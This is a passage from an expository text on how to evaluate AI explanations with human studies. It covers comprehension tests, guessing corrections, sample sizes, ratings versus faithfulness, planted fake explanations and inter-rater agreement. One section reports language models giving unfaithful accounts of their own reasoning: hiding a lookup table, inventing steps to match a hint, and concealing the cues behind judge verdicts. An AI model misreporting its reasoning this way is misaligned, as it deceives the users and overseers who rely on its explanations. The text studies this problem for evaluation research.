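In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) designed a test around this problem. They trained a neural network on home-equity credit data and presented it as a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Some of their 316 participants saw a weighted list of the inputs. Others saw individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one applicant's score would change if one input varied and the rest stayed the same. Everyone answered five questions about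 each of two new applicants, and every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Question | Weighted list | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Which two inputs had the biggest impact on this score? | Answerable | Cannot tell |
| Did this input's current value count for or against the applicant? | Answerable | Cannot tell |
| If this input increased, would the score rise or fall? | Cannot tell | Answerable |
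| What single change would bring the score to 50? | Cannot tell | Answerable |
| Does this also hold for all other applicants? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

With either explanation, four of the ten questions could be answered and six could not. Participants who had only the weighted list answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly but recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. With the curves, participants recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable ones. In interviews before the main study, one of nine people reasoned from the weighted list that three inputs counted against the applicant, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". The list doesn't support this, since a negative contribution doesn't show how a higher value would change the result.

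Some of these errors may come from the question's wording. All nine interviewees judged an input's importance from the slope or shape of its curve. The answer key counts this as a mistake because the curve does not measure how much the current value contributed. But someone who takes "biggest impact" to mean "would change the score most" could reasonably choose the steepest curve. A pilot in which people explain their answers would show how often they read the question this way.

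Two other groups could first question a chatbot about sample applicants. One group's chatbot pointed out when the explanation could not answer their question and why. The other group used the full version, the Explanation Navigator, which also showed them another explanation that could. The researchers removed the chatbot before the test, so participants had to rely on what they had learned.

| | Unanswerable questions recognised, weighted list | Unanswerable questions recognised, ICE curves |
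|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

A person who ticks "cannot tell" for every question gets 60% overall, which beats the average of either group that had only the explanation. Evaluators should therefore report scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, as Xuan and colleagues did. Their separate scores show that the Navigator did more than make people cautious, because its users also did better on answerable questions than people who had only the explanation. These scores are also more reliable than the paper's overall ones. For the group with only the weighted list, 67.6% on the four answerable questions and 28.7% on the six unanswerable ones average out at 44.3%, but the paper reports 49.3%.

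### Testing after people have read the explanation

A test can leave the explanation on the screen or take it away. The first resembles the situation of an applicant who can keep her refusal letter and reread it, and the second that of a clerk who explains decisions at a counter and may have to remember how the model works.

In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) measured what 122 people understood after seeing explanations of recommendations. Each explanation gave the same kinds of information, such as price, travel and availability, in six sentences, and only the order of the sentences changed. One order was based on what the participant had emphasised in four earlier written responses, and it placed side by side the two topics that the participant had most often mentioned together.

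Participants answered 86.5% of the questions correctly with their own order. They got 66.0% with an order based on another participant's responses, 63.9% with one based on everyone else's, and 73.0% when a language model chose the order from their own profile. The study found no reliable effect of the order on whether they accepted the recommendation.

These are large differences for sentences with identical wording. But a question that people answer after reading also tests their memory, and a familiar order might help them remember a price without helping them understand why it matters. An evaluator could separate memory from understanding by leaving the explanation on the screen for half of the participants. If the personal order helps only the participants who have to answer from memory, it improves their recall rather than their understanding.

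### Matching examples to a description

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) used a matching test to evaluate explanations of how training changes a language model. Developers often train such models with an automatic reward, and it can be hard to tell what behaviour the reward encourages. The paper's method, Obj-Disco, describes that behaviour in words, such as "increase response length and verbosity", and selects example responses from successive stages of training. Participants saw the examples and had to pick the right description from four options.

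Participants chose correctly 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the examples were chosen at random, which is almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. If the margins of error are 95% intervals, they suggest a little over 200 answers for each type of example. The paper's statistical test treats all the answers as independent, which overstates the evidence if the same person gave many of them.

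The result for the random examples shows that the four options did not give the answer away. If the distractors had been obviously wrong, people would have picked the right description whichever examples they saw.

### Correcting for guessing

A raw score of 39.9% is hard to interpret, because a quarter of blind guesses among four options will be right. The usual correction subtracts the chance score and divides by the room that is left above it. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *k* the number of options, the corrected score is

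(*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

Suppose someone gets 14 of 20 four-option questions right. Then *p* is 0.70 and the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. This is the score of a person who knew 12 answers and guessed the other 8, getting 2 right. With only two options per question, the same 14 correct answers would give (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40.

By this formula, participants who saw Obj-Disco's examples scored 0.20 and those who saw random examples scored 0.01. The method's examples clearly helped, but people still usually failed to identify the right description.

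The correction assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. Someone who can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, so the formula gives her too much credit. It also doesn't suit the "cannot tell" option, because cautious people choose it far more often than one time in four. The evaluator should publish both the raw and corrected scores.

### A group without the explanation

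Participants will answer some questions about the loan model correctly without reading the explanation, because they already expect, for example, that a bank will refuse people with no income. Correcting for guessing doesn't remove the effect of this prior knowledge. The evaluator has to measure it by putting the same questions to a control group that hasn't seen the explanation.

If people who read the points table get 70% of yes-or-no questions right and the control group gets 60%, the table added only 10 points. Comparing the readers with a coin toss would put the gain at 20. Colin and colleagues similarly found, in a control experiment for the image-choice tests of network units, that people could score 60% rather than the assumed 50%.

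A control group can also show when a model makes people's estimates worse. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people with a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better than people without one. But they did worse on the apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for about $649,000 and which the two-input model valued at $1.19 million. If the researchers had compared only the four ways of presenting a model, they would have missed that all four made estimates for this apartment worse.

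The groups should differ as little as possible apart from the explanation. If one group spends five minutes studying examples and the other goes straight to the questions, the first may do better just because it had more practice. Showing the control group random examples, as Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin did, gives both groups similar work. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people with a chatbot took about 16 minutes and people without one took 10, so part of the chatbot's benefit may come from the extra time. Time explains little of the Navigator's advantage over the simpler chatbot, since those two groups' times differed by only half a minute.

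Every group in Xuan and colleagues' study saw an explanation, so the study measures what the chatbot adds. Measuring what the explanation itself adds would require different questions, because "cannot tell from this explanation" makes no sense to someone who hasn't seen one.

### How many people to test

Imagine that each participant answers a single yes-or-no question about the loan model. The evaluator expects 60% of the control group to get it right and wants to detect a rise to 70%. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

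*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual answers vary. With *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.7,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353.

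The evaluator needs about 350 people per group, or 700 in total. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect. About 80 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 80%, but detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,500 per group.

Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get others right. If each person answers *m* questions and the correlation between one person's answers is *r*, the evaluator multiplies *n* by [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] / *m*. This factor is 1 when the answers are perfectly correlated, so extra questions don't reduce the number of people in that case. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 0.28 and the requirement falls to about 100 people per group.

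Xuan and colleagues scored each person on ten questions and calculated that they needed 53 people per group, assuming a medium-sized effect. That assumption turned out to be cautious, since the Navigator raised recognition of unanswerable questions by 37 and 44 percentage points. The groups were too small to detect smaller differences. Among people with the weighted list, users of the simpler chatbot got 79.2% of the answerable questions right and users of the Navigator got 80.4%. This difference was not significant, but that does not show that the two chatbots are equally good on answerable questions.

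Another way to need fewer participants is to give everyone every version, as Munduku and Negre did. A poor reader then lowers the scores of all four sentence orders, so differences between people largely cancel out. The evaluator has to vary which version comes first, because people improve with practice and may use what they learned from one version on the next.

### How a test can go wrong

Participants may answer from general knowledge. "Would the model prefer an applicant with more savings?" tests common sense more than understanding of the explanation. Lage and colleagues avoided this by asking about fictional aliens, but this also removed the prior beliefs that cause real misunderstandings. An evaluator can keep the realistic setting and choose questions where the model behaves differently from what people expect. Many people would guess that a lender treats a 25-year-old and a 50-year-old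 differently, so "Would the decision change if Omar were 25 years older?" tests whether they noticed that the points table ignores age.

An explanation can also leak the answer. If the applicant has read that $14,000 in her account would have got her the loan, she can answer "Would the model approve you with $14,000?" by copying. Asking about $16,000 is a little better, because she has to decide whether the advice applies beyond the exact figure. In forward simulation the leak is often less obvious. A refusal letter that begins "Unfortunately" lets anyone predict the model's decision without reading the reasons. The evaluator should hide the decision, remove any wording that reveals it and ask about new cases, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their twelve new apartments. If the wording has to stay, the evaluator can measure how much it reveals by showing a control group only the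 opening line.

The participants may also differ from the people who will use the explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accepted only workers with approval ratings above 97%, who are used to following instructions carefully. Xuan and colleagues required a desktop computer, while many applicants would read the bank's message on a phone. Paid participants have no loan at stake, so they may read less carefully than someone who needs the money, or more calmly than someone who has just been refused it.

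Excluding people who do badly on practice questions makes this worse. Lage and colleagues had good reason to exclude them, since many recruits were rushing through to get paid. Their comparisons between versions of the rules are still fair because each remaining participant saw several versions. But a bank can't exclude customers who fail to understand its letters. If it tests two letters on separate groups and drops everyone who fails a practice question about their letter, it will drop more of the weakest readers from the group with the confusing letter, and that group may then score better. The bank should analyse everyone it assigned to each letter, and check separately for people who did not read it at all.

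## Checking ratings against performance and against the model

Suppose applicants give the bank's refusal letter an average of 4.5 out of 5 for clarity. This rating doesn't establish that they know why the bank refused them, or that the reasons in the letter are true. The bank has to look at what applicants can do after reading the letter to find out whether they understood it, and compare the letter with the model to find out whether it is true.

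### Ratings and predictions from the same people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 students rate explanations and predict models' outputs. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

In the forward simulation test, students saw 16 examples of a model's predictions and predicted its output for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of its original prediction. The researchers chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

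The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" There were five methods. LIME lists weighted inputs, Anchor gives a rule, Prototype shows a similar known case, Decision Boundary shows edits that would change the prediction, and Composite combines the other four. The table gives each method's average rating and the change in correct predictions, in percentage points, once students had the explanations.

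| Method | Film reviews: rating | Film reviews: change | Personal records: rating | Personal records: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on the personal records was statistically significant. Composite had the second-highest rating for both kinds of data, but it hardly helped on the records. No group took the test twice without explanations, so some of the gains may come from practice.

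Hase and Bansal then checked whether students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict correctly in the counterfactual test. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For personal records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3 percentage points.

They found no evidence that ratings predict performance, but they note that they haven't ruled out a relationship. If the true effect were at the upper end of the range, ratings would be useful, since five points per step adds up to about 20 points between a rating of 2 and a rating of 6. Across the five methods in the table, average ratings and gains have a correlation of about 0.5 for each kind of data, although five methods are far too few to rely on. An evaluator who wants to use ratings in place of a test should therefore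 first show that the two correlate for that kind of explanation and reader.

One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can seem satisfying without helping. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". Students had to predict the model's output for an edited version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes. A reader might well accept "bittersweet" as the reason for the original classification, but the rule doesn't apply to a review without that word. The model changed its answer to negative, and students got only 7 of 13 predictions right using the various explanations.

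### A preference that depended on the task

People may also prefer a different explanation when they have a decision to make. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI classified each plate by whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of its nutrients, and it was wrong on a quarter of them. It explained each answer with either four plates it had identified as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

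In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people gave their own answer, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and both types of explanation to help them.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answer: preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI's answer: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Giving their own answer: preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
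| Giving their own answer: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Giving their own answer: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to decide for themselves preferred the explanations that listed ingredients, but were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with them than with the other type. The prediction task, a form of forward simulation, would not have revealed this problem, because people did equally well on it with both types of explanation. A bank that wants to know whether its loan officers will catch the model's mistakes has to give them applications to decide.

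Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction task forced people to study the explanations, whereas people making their own decisions could save effort by trusting the AI. The comparison is based on only about three AI mistakes per person for each type of explanation, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the types. But the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

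Eleven people also thought aloud while making their own decisions. Eight preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more carefully than usual, so an evaluator shouldn't use such interviews to predict which explanation people will prefer in ordinary use.

### Explanations with nothing in them

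Another way to test a rating is to see whether people score placebic explanations, which contain no information, lower than useful ones. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared the two in a chess lesson for online workers.

The workers practised on up to ten puzzles, and a program recommended the best move when they made a mistake. They then attempted five puzzles without help. One group received only the recommendations. A second also received placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they could have guessed. A third received "actionable" explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", where a fork means that the pawn attacks both pieces at once.

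The score for each puzzle was 1 / √(moves × seconds), so someone who solved it in two moves and 32 seconds scored 0.125. In the final test, the group with actionable explanations averaged 0.129, significantly more than the placebic group's 0.102 (*p* = 0.024). The group without explanations averaged 0.110. In a survey afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice (*p* = 0.50), their satisfaction with the program (*p* = 0.85) or their ratings of how well it explained its moves (*p* = 0.21).

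The survey alone would have given an evaluator no reason to prefer the actionable explanations. But each group had only about 30 respondents, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. The actionable group didn't do significantly better on the test than the group without explanations. The analysis left out 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. These exclusions probably didn't create the difference, since they removed 43% or 44% of attempts in every group.

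Shymanski and colleagues claim more in their abstract than their results support. They say they demonstrated that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality, but neither kind they tested raised it significantly above the level of the group without explanations. They also wrote the explanations themselves, and they tested whether people learned chess, not whether people understood a model.

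### Feeling sure until the test

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth and have found it for bicycles, zips and political policies. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it among people without technical training who read explanations of a loan model.

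Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Shading based on SHAP showed how much each input had raised or lowered that risk. The researchers observed 40 people in moderated sessions and tested another 107 online. In both groups, people were less confident that they understood the model after the researchers had examined their understanding.

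A set of local explanations can easily create this illusion. After reading explanations for 16 applicants, a lender knows which inputs the model uses and whether each one helped or hurt those applicants. She may then assume she knows how the model treats everyone. But the model may combine inputs so that a poor credit record counts heavily against one applicant and hardly matters for another.

The fall in confidence may be only a rough correction. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people also become less confident that they understand something after trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon. A lender who struggles to explain how a zip works may become less sure that she understands the loan model, without finding a particular gap in her knowledge of it. Evaluators should therefore ask everyone for ratings at the same point, preferably after the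 test, and not compare ratings given before a test in one study with those given after a test in another.

### Why raters cannot see whether an explanation is true

Readers can understand an explanation perfectly and still learn something false about the model. Raters are badly placed to notice this, so Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep raters' judgements out of tests of faithfulness. Suppose two banks refuse the same applicant and both write, "Your balance was too low," but only one bank's model used her balance. Raters who see the application, the decision and the letter have the same material in both cases, so they have no basis for scoring the letters differently, however many raters there are.

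Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging explanations by comparing them with answers people have marked as correct. If a model wrongly turns down a good applicant, credit analysts might list the factors that should have counted. A faithful explanation won't match their list, because the model relied on the wrong factors.

The problem gets worse when developers use ratings to choose or improve explanations. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the reader. By this definition, a letter that leaves out minor details to be readable is persuasive, though leaving them out may be a good idea. But people tend to trust explanations that fit their expectations. If the bank tries ten versions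 of its letter and keeps the one with the highest rating, it may be choosing the version closest to what applicants already believed. Herman thinks the same can happen to a research field, as journals publish the methods with the best results and other researchers copy them.

Herman's paper contains no experiments, but a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which Buçinca and colleagues cite, gives some support for the worry. Participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. The study shows that misleading explanations can win approval, but not how often developers produce them by accident.

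Herman proposes separating the task of explaining the model accurately from that of making the explanation readable. Developers would first produce the most accurate explanation they can, such as a 40-level decision tree, and measure how well it matches the model. They would then simplify it for human readers, for example by cutting the tree to ten levels. If the full tree reproduced 98% of the model's decisions and the short one 90%, the bank would know how much accuracy it had lost and could decide whether that was acceptable before anyone rated the short tree.

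### A fluent account of a different calculation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a good case for testing Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. Researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, which covered adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, but didn't mention the lookup table.

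Most raters would probably give that account full marks, since it is clear and matches the way many people learned to add at school. A comprehension test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a reader who believes that the model carries digits will correctly predict an answer of 95.

The example also counts against Pinto and Paquette's claim in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that forward simulation is "a very direct measurement of faithfulness", on the grounds that people can only predict accurately from a faithful explanation. The account of carrying digits leads to accurate predictions but leaves out part of what the model did, so forward simulation is better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones.

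Someone who only wants a model to do sums may not care whether its real method differs from the one it describes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that language models' explanations of their own decisions help to predict their behaviour, which can be valuable even if the explanations leave things out. The omissions become a problem when the model is given an unusual case in which the two methods produce different answers.

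In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach 4. In tests of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports similar omissions when language models compare two texts. Superficial cues, such as a text's stated source, often changed the models' verdicts, but the models did not mention these cues.

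### What judges can check with access to the model

Ratings are still legitimate evidence of readability and satisfaction. If half the applicants say they couldn't follow the letter, the bank has learned that the letter is hard to read, and only the applicants can say whether they are satisfied with it. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies when the bank presents those answers as evidence that the letter is true.

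Their argument is also weaker against a committee that can do more than read. Barez and colleagues sort the failures they describe by what an investigator needs in order to find them.

| What the judges have | What they can do | Example of a fault they could find |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Look for contradictions | The model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment. |
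| The ability to run the model | Change the input and compare the answers | The model adopts an answer from a hint and does not mention the hint. |
| The model's internal activity | Trace the calculation | The model says that it carried digits but also used a lookup table. |

Running the loan model would already help the judges a great deal. Suppose the letter says the applicant's balance was too low, but the model relied on her postcode. The judges raise her balance to $14,000, and the model still refuses her. They restore the balance and change the postcode, and the model approves her. They have found both errors that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* names, which are spurious attribution (giving importance to an input that had no influence) and critical omission (leaving out an input that did).

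But changing one input at a time can give the wrong result. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has a low balance or lives in certain postcodes, and both are true of the applicant. Changing either one alone makes no difference, so judges who don't also try changing both together might conclude that neither mattered. With 23 inputs, as in the FICO contest, there are 253 pairs to try, and some models depend on combinations of three or more. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests that remove the supposedly important parts of an input rely on the assumption that each part contributes independently, though they don't necessarily endorse that assumption.

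Judges also need to run these tests rather than guess the results. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people with university degrees which sentences in a model's written reasoning affected a later sentence. To create the answer key, the researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite the later one. Participants chose from four options and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

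In one question, the model was working out how far James runs in a week and wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." People had to pick the earlier sentence that affected this one. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because the model wrote something else when the researchers removed that sentence, though the obvious choice was an earlier sentence that mentioned the 60 metres. This answer key may overstate how badly people misread the reasoning, because a sentence that affects the next one does not always affect the solution. Removing the filler could have delayed the statement about 60 metres without changing the final answer.

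Checks on the model can therefore disagree, so a committee should report exactly what it tested. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or group of inputs, rather than whether it is perfectly faithful, because they think almost no method ever will be.

For example, the judges could draw 60 refusals at random and check whether correcting the problem named in each letter leads to approval. If all 60 pass, the judges can be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of such letters would fail (the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks). That is useful evidence for applicants who want to know what to change, but it doesn't show that the letters mention everything the model used, and it doesn't apply to kinds of applicants missing from the sample.

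### Planting bad explanations

An evaluator can test how much a committee notices by mixing in explanations known to be bad. Hoffman and colleagues used deliberately bad explanations to test their satisfaction scale, but combined several faults in each. Planting one fault at a time is more informative, because the evaluator can then work out which scores should fall.

An empty explanation only restates the decision. A shuffled explanation is a real explanation of another applicant's decision. For a third kind, the evaluator trains a copy of the model on applications with scrambled outcomes, then runs the usual explanation method on the copy. The result looks like the method's normal output but describes a model that learned nothing useful about lending.

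The table shows how the sample rubric would rate each of these for the refused applicant, who had 50 points for income and 20 for her balance.

| Explanation | Text | Ease of understanding | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | "Income: 50 points. Balance: 20 points. Age: 0 points. You needed 120 points." | 4 | 4 |
| Empty | "Your application did not meet our lending criteria." | 2 | 1 |
| Shuffled | "Income: 90 points. Balance: 10 points. Age: 0 points. You needed 120 points." | 4 | 3 |
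| From the scrambled model | "Age: 45 points. Income: 10 points. You needed 120 points." | 4 | 2 |

The false lists are as easy to read as the real one, so they should keep their score of 4 for ease of understanding. A judge who lowers that score after seeing the points table is probably letting one criterion affect the other.

The shuffled list also exposes a fault in the rubric. The list gets 3 for transparency because it names the right inputs, although both of its numbers are wrong. An honest letter that named the same inputs without numbers would get the same score. The rubric needs another rule, for example that an explanation scores at most 1 if the points table contradicts any of its statements. Trying out planted explanations before the committee meets gives the evaluator time to fix problems like this.

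Judges can miss even obvious faults. In Buçinca and colleagues' prediction experiment, the AI sometimes gave the wrong ingredients, such as avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. In about half of these cases, participants still said it had based its decision on appropriate ingredients. They did the same with inappropriate example plates.

The planted explanations should have the same length and layout as the real ones, and the evaluator should place them at random. The evaluator can tell judges that some explanations may be faulty, but not how many or which ones. The evaluator leaves the planted explanations out of the final averages and never sends them to real applicants.

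An evaluator can measure how well a judge tells good explanations from bad ones by comparing every real explanation with every planted one and counting how often the real one gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a judge gives five real explanations 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 for transparency, and five planted ones 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The real ones win 19.5 of the 25 comparisons, or 78%. A judge who couldn't tell them apart would average 50%. If she had given one of the planted 4s a 2 instead, the result would have been 88%. Five of each is too few to assess one judge, because a single rating can change the result by 10 percentage points.

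The evaluator should calculate this separately for each kind of fault, because a committee may notice every empty letter but miss most of the shuffled ones, and an average would hide that. It also helps to plant subtler fakes, such as a true letter with one reason replaced by a plausible false one, because judges who catch an empty letter may still accept a fluent false account like the one about carrying digits.

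If most judges give false explanations high scores for transparency, they may have lacked the points table or the time to use it, so replacing them may not help. The evaluator can give them what they lacked and repeat the exercise with new explanations. If the scores still don't separate real explanations from false ones, the evaluator should drop transparency from the results and report only what the judges could assess.

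## Measuring agreement and making the study repeatable

A committee that catches planted fakes can tell good explanations from bad ones, but its scores may still depend heavily on who gave them and when. Suppose a credit analyst gives a refusal letter 4 out of 5 for ease of understanding. A colleague might give the same letter a 2, and the analyst herself might give it a 3 next month. Another research team that repeated the study might give most letters a 2. An evaluator has to check for each of these problems separately, because five analysts who attended the same training session may agree closely on scores that other analysts would not give.

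### Why 84% agreement can be poor

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which judges give the same score. For example, if two judges each pass or fail the same 50 explanations, it is the percentage of the 50 that both pass or both fail.

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 40 | 4 |
| Judge A fails | 4 | 2 |

The two judges agree on 42 of the 50 explanations, or 84%. But each judge passes 44 explanations, or 88%. If they had each chosen those 44 at random, both would have passed an explanation about 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88) and both would have failed it about 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12), so they would have agreed about 79% of the time.

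Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.24.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here the judges could have exceeded chance agreement by up to 21 percentage points, but they exceeded it by only 5. Nearly all their agreement was on explanations that both passed. Judge B failed only two of the six explanations that Judge A failed, which should concern a bank that hired them to catch bad letters.

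Kappa also depends on the proportion of explanations that pass. If both judges had passed the same 21 explanations, failed the same 21 and disagreed on the other eight, they would still have agreed 84% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.68. An evaluator should therefore publish the four counts as well as kappa, and be careful about comparing kappas from samples with very different pass rates. Fifty explanations are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval around 0.24 of about −0.24 to 0.72.

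### Which statistic suits which scores

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges who sort items into categories. Its basic form treats ratings of 4 and 5 as no closer than ratings of 1 and 5. A weighted version counts close ratings as partial agreement, and Fleiss' kappa extends the basic idea to more than two judges.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

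where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between scores of the same item and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores drawn at random from the whole set. The evaluator decides how to measure disagreement. For pass or fail, every mismatch counts as 1, while for numerical ratings it is usual to square the difference. In the invented case, *D*ₒ is 0.16. The pool contains 88 passes and 12 fails, and two scores drawn from it differ 21.3% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.213 = 0.25, almost the same as kappa. Alpha also works with any number of judges and when some judges have skipped items.

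The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from differences between the explanations, rather than from differences between judges or random error. Its several versions can give very different results. Suppose Judge A gives four explanations 5, 4, 3 and 2, and Judge B gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. The judges never give the same score, so percentage agreement is zero. The consistency version of the ICC ignores Judge B always being one point stricter and gives 1, while the absolute-agreement version treats that difference as disagreement and gives 0.77. Consistency is enough for a bank that only wants to pick the best explanation, but a bank that requires a minimum score of 3 needs absolute agreement, because the third explanation passes with Judge A and fails with Judge B.

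| Statistic | Suitable scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any categories | High by chance when most items get the same score |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two judges; weighted version for ordered scores | Depends on the mix of items |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or numbers; any number of judges; gaps allowed | Depends on how the evaluator measures disagreement |
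| Intraclass correlation | Numerical ratings, two or more judges | Assumes equal steps on the scale; low when all items are similar |

### The same judge, two weeks later

An evaluator can check whether a judge agrees with herself by showing her some of the explanations again under new codes. A gap of about two weeks is sensible, because after an hour she may remember her scores, and after a year she may have changed her mind for good reasons. The evaluator can then calculate the same statistics, treating the judge's two sets of scores as if they came from two judges.

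Each judge's consistency when scoring the same explanations twice can help explain why judges disagree with each other. Suppose two analysts' scores have an ICC of 0.4. If the ICC between each analyst's own first and second scores is also only 0.4, the rubric may be too vague or the task too hard, and clearer descriptions or more judges should help. If it is 0.9 for each analyst, the two have stable but different ideas of what makes a good explanation, and the evaluator should ask for their reasons before averaging their scores.

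### How many judges to average

An average over several judges is more reliable than one judge's score, because some of their errors cancel out. If one judge's reliability is *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* judges as

*R* = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Reliability here means how closely the committee's averages would correlate with those of another committee of the same size and kind. If *r* is 0.4, reliability is 1.2/1.8 = 0.67 with three judges and 2.4/3.0 = 0.80 with six. Each further judge adds less, and it takes 14 to reach 0.90. If *r* is 0.2, reliability with six judges is only 0.60.

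The formula assumes that judges make their errors independently. If they discussed the explanations first, or if the same instructions misled all of them, they share some errors that averaging won't remove.

Reliable scores can also measure the wrong thing. If a rubric gave 5 for transparency to any explanation longer than 100 words, judges would count the words and agree almost perfectly, but their scores would measure length rather than how much the explanation discloses. An evaluator who keeps simplifying a criterion until the judges agree may end up with a rule like this.

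### Nine judges who hardly agreed

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report an unusually full set of agreement statistics. They built a system that answers questions about the parts of a neural network, such as which parts encode smiling. Beginners, intermediates and experts rated its answers from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. These are some of the average scores for its answers about a network that generates faces.

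| Criterion | Beginners | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 4.08 | 4.19 | 3.75 |
| Correctness | 4.29 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Specificity | 4.23 | 4.13 | 4.05 |
| Usefulness | 3.89 | 4.07 | 3.50 |
| All seven criteria | 4.17 | 4.11 | 3.76 |

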